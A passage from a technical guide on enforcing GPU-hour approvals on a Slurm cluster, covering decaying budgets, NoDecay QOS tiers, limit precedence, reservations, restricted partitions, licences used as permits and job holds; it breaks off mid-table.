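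The limit works only with Slurm's multifactor priority plugin, which is the default, and slurmctld doesn't enforce it on the root association. ManKier's *sacctmgr*, a copy of the manual page for the command that manages these records, warns that `sacctmgr` may still display the value there. When a site wanted to give its users allocations like bank balances, SchedMD's engineer pointed it to this limit and repeated the warning (SchedMD's *Bank Account Allocations, and Node-Based Accounting*). A budget for the whole company therefore has to be set one level down, on `research`.

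### How recorded use decays

By default, the 50,000 GPU-hour allowance set with `GrpTRESMins` refills over time, because Slurm continually reduces its record of past use. Slurm uses the same record for fair-share scheduling, which gives priority to jobs from groups that have used less than their share. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* explains that the record shrinks because recent use should count for more than older use. `PriorityDecayHalfLife` sets the speed. With the default of 7 days, 1,000 GPU-hours count as 500 after one week and 250 after two.

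A little arithmetic gives the rate of use a budget really allows. Suppose that a team uses r GPUs without a break and that the half-life is T seconds. Every second, the team adds r GPU-seconds to the record, and Slurm multiplies what was already there by a factor D. In SchedMD's *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?* (2021), an engineer gives the formula from the source code:

```
D = 1 - 0.693 / T          (0.693 is ln 2, rounded)
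```

The record is then the sum of the latest second's use, the previous second's use times D, the one before that times D², and so on:

```
U = r + rD + rD² + ...  =  r / (1 - D)  =  r × T / ln 2
```

If a team keeps r GPUs in constant use, its usage record stops growing at r × T / ln 2 GPU-hours, where T is the half-life in hours. At that point, decay removes GPU-hours as fast as the team adds them. With a half-life of 7 days (168 hours), the record levels off at about 242 GPU-hours per GPU, so a budget of 50,000 GPU-hours lets the team use about 206 GPUs indefinitely.

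Over a year, 206 GPUs provide about 1.8 million GPU-hours, more than the planned run needs. If the team used its full 50,000 GPU-hours at once and then continued at the rate its recorded usage decays, the run would finish in about 288 days without exceeding the limit.

It could go that fast only with small jobs, because `safe` requires room for a job's full request. After one 512-GPU job of four days, recorded usage is about 40,600 GPU-hours. It takes another 39 days to fall far enough before a second job of the same size can start.

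The half-life matters as much as the budget itself. Here is what 50,000 GPU-hours allows at three settings:

| Half-life | GPUs in constant use | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,444 | 12.6 million |
| 7 days | 206 | 1.8 million |
| 30 days | 48 | 0.42 million |

The setting applies to the whole cluster, and an administrator may have good reasons unrelated to budgets for changing it. In reply to Sanjiv (2025), in *User wise Fairshare configuration*, SchedMD's engineer suggested a half-life of one day, which clears 96.9% of an idle user's recorded usage in five days. That is reasonable for fair-share priority, but if the company did the same, it would multiply every decaying budget on the cluster by seven without changing any limits.

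Cutting the budget doesn't solve the problem, because it would block work that needs no approval. To hold a team to 50,000 GPU-hours a year with a 7-day half-life, the company would have to set a limit of about 1,400 GPU-hours. A 512-GPU job would use that up in less than three hours.

### Budgets that do not refill

A decaying budget controls how fast a team can use the machines over the long term. But an approval is for a run of a certain size, so it needs a grant that the team can spend only once.

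One way to get this is to set `PriorityDecayHalfLife` to 0, which turns decay off. According to ManKier, the site must then also set `PriorityUsageResetPeriod`, which clears every association's usage record daily, weekly, monthly, quarterly or yearly. A yearly reset gives the team 50,000 GPU-hours per calendar year, though it can use one year's allowance in late December and the next from 1 January. The value `NOW` clears the records whenever slurmctld starts or rereads its configuration, so leaving it in the file refills every association's budget each time.

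These settings also change fair-share priorities for everyone. Without decay, a team that was busy in January still has a lower priority in November. SchedMD recommends decay for most sites, because without it groups can run out of budget and leave the cluster idle.

The other way is to set the `NoDecay` flag on a single QOS. The QOS keeps its own record of use, which the half-life and periodic reset don't affect. Once jobs in that QOS use up its `GrpTRESMins`, no more can run until somebody raises the limit or clears the record. The rest of the cluster keeps its usual fair-share priorities.

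The `NoDecay` flag doesn't protect budgets on accounts, though administrators have assumed that it does. In *NoDecay on accounts (or on GrpTRESMins in general)*, Smith (2020) explained that the University of Nevada, Reno, had put budgets on accounts and assigned their users to `NoDecay` QOS tiers. Yarom (2020), who had tested that combination, replied in the same thread that the account's recorded usage still decayed, while the QOS's did not. Smith agreed that he had misread the documentation, and worried about managing so many QOS tiers, since each budget would need its own.

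Oliveira (2022), in *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, described a site where each project has one account and one QOS, with both `NoDecay` and `DenyOnLimit` set. For the planned run, the company could create a QOS with a `GrpTRESMins` of 88,473,600 GPU-minutes, the amount the approver agreed to. Restarts and follow-up jobs in that QOS would draw on the same grant until it ran out.

GPU-hours lost when a hardware fault crashes a job still count toward the limit. In SchedMD's *allow setting tracked billing value for GrpTRESMins on a QOS*, a site with `NoDecay` budgets asked to be able to edit the recorded usage so that it could give refunds. `sacctmgr` can only reset that usage to zero. On the planned run, a reset in the fourth week would give the team the full 1,474,560 GPU-hours again. Raising the limit by the amount lost has the same effect as a refund and leaves a figure that the approver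 can check.

A budget on an individual user may not count that user's earlier use. According to ManKier, an administrator cannot add a partition to an existing association and has to create a new one, which starts with no recorded use. A budget on the team's account avoids this problem because the account's association stays in place.

### Limits on one GPU model

If the company replaces half of its GPUs with a newer model and wants a stricter cap on those, Slurm can limit GPUs by type, for example with `gres/gpu:h100=256`. But if a user asks for GPUs without naming a type, slurmctld doesn't apply the type's limit, even if the job receives GPUs of that type. In SchedMD's example, a user with a limit of one Tesla GPU can request `--gres=gpu:2` and get two Teslas.

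SchedMD calls this a design limitation. Its documented remedy is to combine the limit with a job-submit plugin that makes users name a type every time. The company could add these lines at the start of `slurm_job_submit`, using the pattern from SchedMD's example:

```lua
for _, field in ipairs({"tres_per_job", "tres_per_node",
                        "tres_per_task", "tres_per_socket"}) do
   for item in string.gmatch(job_desc[field] or "", "[^,]+") do
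      if string.match(item, "^gres/gpu[:=]*%d*$") then
         return refuse("Name a GPU model as well as a number.")
      end
   end
end
```

A request for `gpu:8` now fails, and a request for `gpu:h100:8` goes on to the other checks.

The same gap affects the accounting records. According to ManKier, an entry such as `gres/gpu:h100` counts only jobs that asked for that type, while plain `gres/gpu` counts every GPU that Slurm allocates. If a site tracks only the types, Slurm may record a job under the wrong one. The company should track both and keep its main caps on `gres/gpu`, as in the configuration above, so that the caps apply however a user requests GPUs.

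### Lowering a limit and deleting an association

`sacctmgr` sends each change to slurmctld, where it takes effect at once. Raising a limit can release a waiting job within moments, but lowering one doesn't stop jobs that are already running. If the company cuts the language team's limit from 1,024 GPUs to 512 while the team is using 900, the running jobs continue, and new ones wait until the team's total, including the new job, is at most 512.

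A new `MaxWallDurationPerJob` doesn't affect jobs already in the queue either. A 30-day job submitted before the company introduced the four-day limit keeps its 30-day time limit.

With `safe`, slurmctld will not kill a running job for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator cuts the budget after the job starts. A company that wants to withdraw approval of a run should therefore cancel the job as well as lower the limit. SchedMD's wording implies that without `safe`, cutting a GPU-minutes budget can kill running jobs.

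When an administrator deletes an association, Slurm immediately cancels all of its jobs, both running and waiting. This is useful when somebody must lose access at once, but it can also destroy approved work. For example, if the engineer who submitted the planned run leaves the company in the third week and an administrator deletes their association as routine, the run ends. Before the deletion, the team should save the run's progress and arrange for a colleague to continue it.

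Slurm normally keeps a deleted association's record in the database, marked as deleted, and `sacctmgr` shows it with the `WithDeleted` option. But if someone deletes an association within 24 hours of its creation and it never ran a job, Slurm removes the record completely.

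## Quality-of-service tiers: separate limits for approved work

A quality of service, or QOS, is a named set of limits separate from the account tree, so it can allow one approved run without loosening the limits on Ana's other jobs. She chooses a QOS for each job with an option such as `--qos=large`.

Administrators create a QOS in the accounting database with `sacctmgr`. An approval rule needs only the QOS's limits, but a QOS can also have a priority, which moves its jobs up the queue, and a list of other QOS tiers whose running jobs it may interrupt, which Slurm calls preemption. A 256-node run may need one or the other to start on a busy cluster. According to SchedMD, the priority has no effect until the site sets `PriorityWeightQOS` above zero, and preemption by QOS requires `PreemptType=preempt/qos`. On a GPU cluster, Slurm should cancel or requeue the interrupted jobs, because suspended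 jobs keep their GPUs, according to Slurm's `sacctmgr` manual page.

### Who may use a QOS

Each association has a list of the QOS tiers that its jobs may use. Accounts pass their list down to sub-accounts and users, and a list set lower in the tree overrides the one above it. This command adds a tier called `large` to Ana's list for the language team:

```
sacctmgr modify user where name=ana account=language set qos+=large
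```

With `=` instead of `+=`, the command would replace the whole list, and Ana would lose access to `normal`, the tier her everyday jobs use. If the administrator added `large` to the `language` account, everyone on the team would get it, including people who join later. Running `sacctmgr show assoc` with the options `WithRawQOSLevel` and `WOPLimits` shows where in the tree each tier was granted.

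Associations also have a default QOS, which Slurm uses when a job doesn't name one. The company should keep this as `normal` for everybody. If `large` became Ana's default, her jobs would use the approved tier even when she didn't ask for it.

### A job's QOS and a partition's QOS

An administrator can also attach a QOS to a partition by adding `QOS=` to the partition's line in `slurm.conf`. The limits of that QOS then apply to every job in the partition, whatever the job's own QOS. The job doesn't get the partition QOS's priority or preemption rights. Slurm counts usage across the whole QOS, so two partitions with the same QOS share one `GrpTRES` cap.

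In *What are the QOS sacctmgr commands to set the below for all*, Pappas (2021) wanted to limit each user to 24 GPUs. SchedMD's engineer demonstrated a partition QOS on a test system that capped GPUs at 4 per user and 8 in total. One user's second 4-GPU job waited because of the per-user cap. Once two users had filled the 8 GPUs, a third user's job waited, although that user had nothing running.

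At the customer's site, however, users could run 50 one-GPU jobs at once. The engineer said `AccountingStorageEnforce` had to include `qos`. The customer then found that on another system the limits worked only for root, the only user in the accounting database. The engineer confirmed that Slurm can't enforce these limits on users without associations, and the customer decided to write a script to add the associations.

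The engineer also recommended `scontrol show assoc flags=qos`, which prints the limits slurmctld has loaded. The company should run it after every change, because `sacctmgr` shows only the limits stored in the database.

### Which limit applies

The same limit may exist in several places with different values. slurmctld looks for it in this order and uses the first value it finds:

1. the partition's QOS
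2. the job's QOS
3. the user's association
4. the account's association, then each account above it
5. the cluster's association
6. the partition's own limits in `slurm.conf`

slurmctld repeats the search for each kind of limit. In SchedMD's example, a partition QOS allows 20 running jobs and has no limit on submitted jobs, while the user's association allows 4 running and 50 submitted. The user can have 20 jobs running and 50 submitted, so the stricter limit of 4 has no effect.

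A QOS can have the flag `OverPartQOS`, which puts the job's QOS ahead of the partition's.

Time limits and node counts are exceptions. A job must stay within the partition's own limits on these, even though they come last in the list, unless its QOS has the matching flag (`PartitionTimeLimit`, `PartitionMaxNodes` or `PartitionMinNodes`). The company can use this as a backstop. With `MaxNodes=64` on the partition, a job gets at most 64 nodes, or 512 GPUs, even if somebody creates a QOS without a cap or turns off the database limits. The `large` tier would then need `PartitionMaxNodes`.

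A stricter `Grp` limit on an account still applies when the user's own limit is looser, but a QOS can override both. Thiell (2016), in *Different per-account TRES limits in different QoS*, reported that at Stanford a `GrpTRES` value on a QOS replaced the one on the account.

### Two tiers on the example cluster

A common design has one tier for everyday work and another for approved work. `normal` allows 512 GPUs per job, and `large`, which administrators grant by name, allows 2,048:

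```
sacctmgr modify qos normal set Flags+=DenyOnLimit \
   MaxTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=512
sacctmgr add qos large
sacctmgr modify qos large set Flags+=DenyOnLimit \
   MaxTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=2048
```

Suppose Ana submits the planned run (2,048 GPUs for 30 days) without naming a QOS, in a partition that has no QOS of its own. slurmctld applies the 512-GPU per-job limit from the job's QOS, `normal`, and refuses the job without checking the limit on Ana's association. Ben would also be held to 512 GPUs per job, even if an administrator had raised the limit on his association to 1,024, because `normal` now overrides it.

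If Ana has access to `large` and names it, slurmctld finds 2,048 and the GPU count passes. But `large` has no other limits yet, so for each of the rest slurmctld continues down the list to the caps from the last section:

| Limit | The run needs | First value found | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `MaxTRESPerJob` | 2,048 GPUs | 2,048 | `large` | passes |
| `MaxTRESMinsPerJob` | 1,474,560 GPU-hours | 50,000 | cluster | blocked |
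| `MaxWallDurationPerJob` | 30 days | 4 days | cluster | blocked |
| `GrpTRES` | 2,048 GPUs | 1,024 | `language` | blocked |
| `GrpTRESRunMins` | 1,474,560 GPU-hours | 50,000 | `language` | blocked |
| `GrpTRESMins` | 1,474,560 GPU-hours | 50,000 | `language` | blocked |

The run can start only if `large` also defines the other five:

```
sacctmgr modify qos large set \
   MaxTRESMinsPerJob=gres/gpu=88473600 \
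   MaxWallDurationPerJob=30-00:00:00 \
   GrpTRES=gres/gpu=2048 \
   GrpTRESRunMins=gres/gpu=88473600 \
   GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=88473600
```

Forgetting one of these is harmless, since the job falls back to a stricter cap and somebody complains.

The job-submit script needs a change as well. As written, it would hold every job in `large`, approved or not. The test at the end of `slurm_job_submit` should become:

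```lua
if job_desc.qos ~= "large"
      and (gpus > MAX_GPUS or hours > MAX_GPU_HOURS) then
```

A user without access to the `large` QOS can get past the job-submit script by requesting that QOS, but slurmctld will reject the job if `AccountingStorageEnforce` includes `qos`.

The approved run also uses up the team's ordinary allowance. Thiell ran into this at Stanford, where jobs in a special QOS could use the whole cluster but still counted toward the account's cap, so the account's other jobs couldn't start. On the example cluster, the language team's everyday jobs would wait for the whole 30 days because the run alone is over the team's cap of 1,024 GPUs. They would keep waiting after the run ended because, with a half-life of 7 days, the team's recorded use would take another 23 days to fall from about 471,000 GPU-hours on the last day to below 50,000.

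In response to Thiell, SchedMD added a QOS limit, `MaxTRESPerAccount`, which caps each account's use within one QOS. The company could use this limit to move the 1,024-GPU cap from the `language` account to the `normal` QOS, but the GPU-hour budget would still be a problem. It is simpler to give approved runs their own account under `research`, next to `language`, and to grant the `large` QOS only there. Their use would still count toward any `Grp` limits on `research`.

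### Refusing jobs that are too large or too small

With `DenyOnLimit`, slurmctld refuses only jobs that would exceed a limit by themselves, and it checks each job against `Grp` limits as if no other jobs were running. A job that would exceed a limit only in combination with running jobs waits in the queue.

The flag also affects jobs that the job-submit script has put on hold, because slurmctld checks the limits after the plugins run. If the company wants large requests to wait in the queue for an approver, it should leave the flag off `normal`. The approver must then also deal with the cap of 512, because a released job would still exceed it.

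Setting `MinTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=513` on `large` requires each job to request at least 513 GPUs, so nobody can use the approved tier for everyday jobs, and every job recorded under `large` is a large one. A job below the minimum waits until somebody changes it, or slurmctld rejects it if the QOS has `DenyOnLimit`. The drawback is that the team can't use the tier for short tests of the approved run on fewer GPUs.

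### Settings that loosen a cap

Some QOS settings change what other limits mean, and an administrator who looks only at the limits themselves will not notice.

**`LimitFactor`** multiplies the `GrpTRES` and `MaxTRES` limits on associations for jobs in that QOS, but not the limits on the QOS itself. The company could have set `LimitFactor=4` on `large` instead of `MaxTRESPerJob`, which would raise the cluster's limit of 512 GPUs to 2,048. But it would also raise Ben's exception from 1,024 GPUs to 4,096, half the cluster, which nobody approved. Any later increase to an association's limit would also be multiplied by four, so an explicit number on the QOS is safer.

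**`UsageFactor`** multiplies the usage that Slurm records for each job. Sites can set it below 1 so that some work uses less of its budget. If `large` has a budget of 1,474,560 GPU-hours and a factor of 0.5, Slurm records half of what the team uses, so the team can use 2,949,120 GPU-hours. With a factor of 0, Slurm adds nothing to the recorded usage, and the budget never runs out.

The factor also changes the usage recorded for the account. If any QOS open to the language team had a factor of 0, jobs in it would not count toward the team's 50,000 GPU-hour budget. An administrator might deliberately set the factor to 0 to stop an approved run from blocking the team's everyday work, but this would also remove the run's own budget.

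The **`Relative`** flag turns all of a QOS's limits into percentages of the cluster, and Slurm treats anything over 100 as 100%. If somebody added the flag to `normal`, its limit of 512 GPUs would become the whole cluster. The change takes effect only when slurmctld restarts or rereads its configuration, which could be weeks later.

The company should check the flags and factors of every QOS regularly, along with its limits.

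### Limits on two QOS tiers at once

A job can be subject to two QOSes, its own and its partition's. If both set the same type of limit, slurmctld uses the partition's value unless the job's QOS has the `OverPartQOS` flag, in which case it uses the job's. If they set different types of limits, both should apply.

Suppose a company caps a partition at 4,096 GPUs with `GrpTRES` on the partition's QOS, and each person at 1,024 with `MaxTRESPerUser` on the `normal` QOS. SchedMD's changelog for version 25.11.1 includes a fix so that slurmctld enforces both limits when they are on different QOS tiers. This implies that earlier versions could ignore one of them, though the entry doesn't specify which. A site that can't upgrade could put both limits on the same QOS, or test with two small jobs whether both are enforced. According to SchedMD's *Slurm Version 25.11.1 is Now Available* (2025), the release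 also repaired `pam_slurm_adopt`, the module that ties remote logins to a job, which version 25.11 had broken.

Another fix affects heterogeneous jobs, whose components can request different resources. SchedMD's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* reports that slurmctld now checks these jobs against all the limits that apply, even when the limits differ between components. On older versions, the company should test whether its caps hold for heterogeneous jobs or have the job-submit script reject them.

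The company could use this layering to make its default stricter by attaching a QOS with the 512-GPU cap to every partition. A new QOS that an administrator creates for another purpose then couldn't exceed the cap by accident. Only a QOS with the `OverPartQOS` flag can exceed it, so `large` would need that flag.

### What a grant approves

The two tiers stop Ana from starting the planned run without permission, whether she uses `sbatch`, slurmrestd or another route, because slurmctld applies the limits to its own count of GPUs. She could still split the run into 512-GPU jobs under `normal`, though the team's other caps would slow that down.

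She also can't grant herself access. Coordinators can change limits within their accounts, so the company should test whether they can also grant access to the `large` QOS. If they can, accounts that use it should have no coordinators.

The main weakness is that the grant applies to Ana's association rather than to a specific run, so once she has it, she can submit any program that fits the limits.

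The grant doesn't expire either, so if an administrator gives Ana access in March and forgets to remove it, she can still use it in October. The budget on `large` won't stop her, because with a half-life of 7 days, constant use of 2,048 GPUs levels off at about 496,000 recorded GPU-hours, about a third of the budget. That always leaves room for another 19-day job, so Ana could keep a quarter of the cluster busy indefinitely on one approval.

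Removing `large` from her list with `qos-=large` closes this gap, but somebody has to remember to do it. Moving a waiting job into another QOS is another way around the tiers. According to SchedMD's changelog, slurmctld has rechecked the limits when a job is moved this way since version 25.11.5.

`sacctmgr list transactions` gives a fairly good record of grants, showing who made each change, when, and what it was. It doesn't include the reason or the training plan, so the company has to store those elsewhere.

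### One QOS for each run

A stricter design gives each approved run its own QOS, for example `run-0147`. Its limits match the approved amounts, its description gives the approval number, and only the people working on the run can use it. With the `NoDecay` flag, approval ends when the GPU-hours run out, even if nobody removes the grant. The job-submit script has to recognise these names as well as `large`, for instance by checking its local file of approvals.

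The QOS name also helps match the program to the approval. Since version 26.05, which Garey (2026) announced in May, Slurm passes the name of the job's QOS to the prolog, a script that a site can set Slurm to run before a job's own work begins. The prolog can use the name to look up the approved fingerprint, compare it with the program on disk and stop the job if they differ. With a single `large` tier, the name wouldn't identify which approval to look up.

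Budgets need some room for hardware faults. Suppose a node fails on day 10 and Slurm requeues the job. The run has used 491,520 GPU-hours and has 983,040 left, which is 20 days' worth. But the requeued job still has a 30-day time limit, and with `safe` slurmctld won't start it unless all 30 days fit in the budget. The team can shorten the time limit to 20 days, but then it can't redo the work lost since the last save. An extra 5% would cover 36 hours of the run. The approver can include this from the start or add it later:

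```
sacctmgr modify qos run-0147 set GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu+=4423680
```

The `+=` form for these limits is new in 25.11. On older versions, the administrator has to enter the new total.

The extra work is mostly upkeep. For each run, an administrator creates a QOS with six limits and two flags, grants each person access to it, and cleans up at the end. This can be done by hand for three runs a month, but for thirty the company would want a tool that creates the QOS directly from the approval form. That tool needs administrative rights in Slurm, so anyone who can change the tool can approve a run.

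When a run ends, the administrator can delete its QOS, and Slurm will keep the entry on record, as it does for a deleted association.

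## Reservations, restricted partitions and licences: access granted for a set time

A reservation sets aside machines for named people between two dates and then ends automatically, unlike Ana's access to the `large` QOS, which lasts until somebody removes it. Slurm keeps other jobs off the reserved machines during that time. Administrators often use reservations to clear machines for maintenance, but they can also use them to give one team its 256 nodes for a month.

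### Reserving 256 nodes

An administrator creates a reservation with `scontrol`. For the planned run, the command could be:

```
scontrol create reservation reservationname=run-0147 \
   user=ana partition=approved nodecnt=256 \
   starttime=2026-11-02T09:00:00 duration=43200
```

The duration is 30 days, written in minutes, and `approved` is a partition described below. Slurm picks the 256 nodes immediately, so the team can copy its data to them before the reservation starts. By default, it picks only nodes whose running jobs will have reached their time limits by then. Everyday jobs on the example cluster last at most four days, so an administrator who books at least four days ahead can reserve any nodes that no other approved run is using.

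According to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, only root and SlurmUser, the account slurmctld runs under, can create, change or delete reservations. SchedMD's `scontrol` manual page states more loosely that a "privileged user" can delete any reservation, so the company should test whether its operators can too. Ordinary users can delete a reservation open to them only if the site sets `user_resv_delete` or the reservation has the `USER_DELETE` flag. Allowing this is reasonable here, because Ana would benefit from deleting her reservation only by being able to hand machines back early.

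A reservation can be open to specific users, accounts, QOS tiers or partitions, or exclude them with a minus sign, as in `user=-alan`. If the company gives each run its own QOS, it can open the reservation only to that QOS, which ties the reservation's dates to the run's budget. Root and SlurmUser can use every reservation, regardless of its access list.

Ana enters the reservation by naming it:

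```
sbatch --reservation=run-0147 --partition=approved \
   --account=runs --qos=large train.sh
```

The `runs` account is the separate account for approved work. The reservation doesn't lift any database limits, so she still needs the `large` QOS. slurmctld considers her job before jobs in the same partition that have no reservation. The job must fit within the reservation's nodes and time. slurmctld cancels the job after the reservation ends unless the site has set `ResvOverRun`, which lets jobs continue for a while.

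### What the reservation fixes, and what it costs

Ana can use at most 2,048 GPUs and 1,474,560 GPU-hours inside this reservation, however she divides the work into jobs. Unlike a `GrpTRESMins` budget, this allowance doesn't refill. But as with the `large` QOS, she can run any program on the machines.

A job with a 30-day time limit fits a 30-day reservation only if it starts when the reservation does. If the job is an hour late, or if a node fails on day 10 and Slurm requeues the job, it no longer fits and waits until somebody shortens its time limit or an administrator extends the reservation.

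Maintenance can also block Ana's job. If an administrator has booked the whole cluster for maintenance on 14 November, her 30-day job will not start on 2 November, because jobs in her reservation must finish before the maintenance begins.

When a reservation ends, slurmctld removes it from any jobs still waiting for it and holds those jobs. This is the right default for an approval rule because it keeps a job that missed its dates out of the general queue. The `NO_HOLD_JOBS_AFTER_END` flag disables the hold. According to SchedMD's changelog, slurmctld sometimes failed to hold these jobs before version 26.05.

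The drawback of a reservation is that nodes can sit idle. Each day that all 256 nodes are empty wastes 49,152 GPU-hours, as much as the largest everyday job can use in its full four days. If the team spends the first day fixing a bug and the run finishes four days early, the five idle days waste 245,760 GPU-hours, a sixth of the reservation. Some GPU time is also wasted before the reservation starts, because slurmctld only puts jobs on the chosen nodes if they can finish by then.

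Slurm's accounting at least shows who was responsible for the unused time. It divides that time equally among the users or accounts that could have used the reservation, so here all of it would be recorded under Ana. The `PURGE_COMP` flag reduces the waste by deleting the reservation after its last job completes. It also deletes a reservation that has no job within five minutes of its start, so the team would have lost its machines on the day of the bug.

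To withdraw approval, the administrator has to cancel the run and then delete the reservation, because Slurm won't delete a reservation while jobs are running in it.

### Flags that loosen a reservation

With the `FLEX` flag, jobs can start before the reservation begins, continue after it ends and use extra nodes outside it. In SchedMD's example, a 30-minute job on two nodes starts immediately in a one-node reservation that begins in ten minutes and lasts ten minutes. Jette explained in *Add reservation "flex" flag* that reservations are usually meant to keep other people's jobs off the reserved machines, not to confine the reservation's own jobs. An approval has to confine jobs to the approved nodes and time, so the company should leave `FLEX` off.

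`MAGNETIC` lets jobs use a reservation without naming it if they meet its access rules. Van der Vlies (2020), in *SLURM reservations with MAGNETIC flag*, expected such a job to go to the reserved node, but found that it went to a free node elsewhere and used the reserved one only when all the others were busy. On the example cluster, the flag would let Ana's everyday jobs spill onto the approved machines. This wouldn't enlarge the reservation, but it would make it harder to tell afterwards which work the approval covered.

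Sites use the two flags together to guarantee a group a minimum share of a cluster. When Roth asked how to do this for GPUs, Samuel suggested adding `FLEX` to a magnetic reservation so that the group's jobs could also run on GPUs outside it (Samuel and Roth, 2023, *Guarantee minimum amount of GPU resources to a Slurm account*).

Since a 2026 release, reservations with both flags can pick up jobs that extend beyond the reservation's end, according to SchedMD's *Changes in 25.11.8*. A four-day job could therefore start in a one-afternoon reservation that its owner never requested. After upgrading, the company should look for reservations with both flags.

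The `REPLACE` flag, which is easier to overlook, keeps the number of free nodes in a reservation constant by swapping nodes that are in use for idle ones. In SchedMD's example, a two-node reservation still has two free nodes after two one-node jobs start in it. If `run-0147` had this flag and the cluster had another 256 idle nodes, the reservation would have room for a second run of the same size. The 2,048-GPU `GrpTRES` cap on `large` would stop Ana from starting it, which is a good reason to keep both controls.

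Flags such as `DAILY` and `WEEKLY` repeat a reservation with the same people and number of nodes, so the approval renews without anyone deciding to renew it.

### Restricted partitions

A partition can limit its users by account, by QOS or by Unix group. The company could cover the same 1,024 nodes with two partitions:

```
PartitionName=everyday Nodes=ALL Default=YES MaxNodes=64 MaxTime=4-00:00:00
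PartitionName=approved Nodes=ALL ReqResv=YES AllowAccounts=runs AllowQos=large MaxTime=30-00:00:00
```

Because the partitions overlap, everyday jobs can use any node that isn't in a reservation. `approved` has no node limit, so `large` doesn't need a flag to override one.

These rules apply only to the partition they are set on, so if somebody adds a third partition with the same nodes and no limits, users can reach the nodes through it. The company should review every partition whenever it checks `approved`.

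`AllowAccounts` includes sub-accounts. If a partition has an `Allow` list, Slurm ignores the matching `Deny` list, so the company can't admit the `runs` account and then exclude one of its sub-accounts.

Removing a user from a Unix group listed in a partition's `AllowGroups` takes effect only when slurmctld refreshes its own list of permitted users, for example after `scontrol reconfigure`. Slurm also hides the partition from people outside the group, but SchedMD warns against treating this as security, because anyone can still see its job information by requesting the partition's details.

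Administrators can bypass most of these restrictions. Root can use a partition regardless of its `AllowGroups` or `AllowQos` list. `DisableRootJobs=YES` stops root from running jobs there, but anyone who can edit `slurm.conf` can remove that setting. Operators can raise a job's time limit above the partition's `MaxTime` after submission, unless the job-submit script rejects the change, as the one above does.

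With `RootOnly=YES`, only root can start jobs in the partition, though it can do so on behalf of other users. SchedMD suggests this setting for partitions that an outside job manager controls. An approval service could fill that role by taking plans from engineers and submitting the approved jobs itself. Ordinary users can't submit to the partition at all, so this is the strongest restriction a partition offers against them. However, the service needs root access, so a flaw in it could expose the whole cluster. A new service also shouldn't depend on `sbatch --uid`, an obvious way for root to submit as another user, because Slurm 26.05 deprecates it.

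Setting a partition's state to `DOWN` stops waiting jobs from starting but doesn't affect running ones. Deleting the partition from `slurm.conf` makes slurmctld cancel every job in it at the next restart or reconfiguration, including runs that have been going for weeks.

### Making a reservation compulsory

`ReqResv=YES`, in the configuration above, makes slurmctld refuse any job in `approved` that doesn't name a reservation. A QOS can have the same requirement:

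```
sacctmgr modify qos large set Flags+=RequiresReservation
```

Bill Brophy of Bull, a French computer maker, wrote *Patch to add a flag to a partition or qos*, which introduced both settings. Some computing centres already require a reservation for jobs that fill the whole machine.

The QOS flag fixes the problem of forgotten grants, because Ana can't use `large` without a current reservation even if nobody removes her access. Setting the flag on the QOS also covers every partition where `large` works, including any added later.

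Neither setting requires a job to name a particular reservation. If Ana also has access to a one-node debugging reservation with the `FLEX` flag, she may be able to use it to get a much larger job into `approved`. The job-submit script can prevent this by checking the reservation's name against the company's local approvals file.

Slurm can also run a site's own scripts when a reservation starts (`ResvProlog`) and ends (`ResvEpilog`). The company could use them to write both times to its approval record.

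### Licences as approval permits

Some commercial software comes with a fixed number of licences, and a job that can't get one will fail. Slurm can count licences and keep a job waiting until enough are free, according to SchedMD's *Licenses Guide*. Andrus (2022), in *remote license*, described a local licence as a counter in `slurm.conf` and a remote licence as a counter in a database. Slurm doesn't check that a licence corresponds to actual software, so a company can invent one and use it as a permit.

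Four runs of 2,048 GPUs would fill the example cluster, so the company might create four permits by adding `Licenses=large_run:4` to `slurm.conf`. The job-submit script then makes every job over the thresholds request one, including jobs in `large`:

```lua
job_desc.licenses = "large_run:1"
```

This line replaces any other licences the user requested, so a site that also uses licences for software would have to add to the user's list instead. The company should also put `licenses` in the `SIZE` list in `slurm_job_modify`, or a user could try to remove the permit requirement from a waiting job.

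So far this only limits the cluster to four large jobs at a time, and anyone can take a free permit. But only jobs in a reservation can use the licences that it holds. An administrator can therefore lock all four away. SchedMD's reservation guide has a similar example, which reserves every licence for a file system during maintenance:

```
scontrol create reservation reservationname=permits \
   user=root starttime=now duration=infinite \
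   flags=license_only licenses=large_run:4
```

Every large job now waits. To approve Ana's run, the administrator reduces `permits` to three and creates a second reservation, open only to Ana, with one permit and no nodes. This reservation could last 40 days, leaving ten days for the job to wait for machines. This avoids paying for idle nodes, but the run must queue for its 256 nodes like any other job. SchedMD documents these features separately rather than as an approval system, so the company should test the full setup with small jobs first.

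Unlike a node reservation, a permit does not limit the size of a job. One permit covers a job on 600 GPUs or on 8,000, so the QOS still has to set the size limit. Ana can also reuse the permit after her first job finishes, for as long as the reservation lasts.

Companies with several clusters could keep the permits in the accounting database as remote licences, where `sacctmgr` can change the count for every cluster. They would do better to give each cluster a fixed number of permits. Version 26.05 added a `SharedPool` flag that makes the full count available to every cluster, but each cluster can then hand out that many on its own. Without regular reports of actual use from a licence server, which SchedMD strongly recommends combining with the flag, a single permit could start a run on each of two clusters. Permits that a company creates itself have no licence server to provide those reports.

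### Requeued jobs that lost their permits

SchedMD's *Changes in 26.05.0* reports a fix for a bug that had existed since version 25.05. When Slurm requeued a job, the job lost its licence requests, so it could run again without the licences it needed.

This could leave commercial software unable to start. It is worse for an approval permit, because the run continues and nobody notices. After a hardware fault and a requeue, Ana's run would no longer hold its permit, so she could use that permit to start a second large job. If the company withdrew the permit while the run was waiting to restart, the run would restart anyway.

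In the same release, slurmctld also began checking licence requests when it reloads its saved jobs. It holds any waiting job whose request is no longer valid, for instance because an administrator has removed the licence.

A site running 25.05 or 25.11 should check whether its version has the requeue fix before relying on permits. The site can test this by requeuing a small job that holds a permit and running `scontrol show lic` once the job is running again. If the permit shows as free, the version still has the bug.

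## Holding a job until an approver releases it

A hold keeps a queued job from starting until somebody releases it. Slurm holds a job by setting its priority to zero, and slurmctld never starts a job with that priority. A hold is Slurm's closest built-in feature to per-run approval because it applies to one job, whereas a QOS grant applies to a person. The approver can also examine the exact job that will run, since slurmctld already has its script and size.

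### User holds and administrator holds

Slurm has two kinds of hold, and SchedMD's *scontrol*, the manual page for the command that manages them, gives the rules:

| | User hold | Administrator hold |
|---|---|---|
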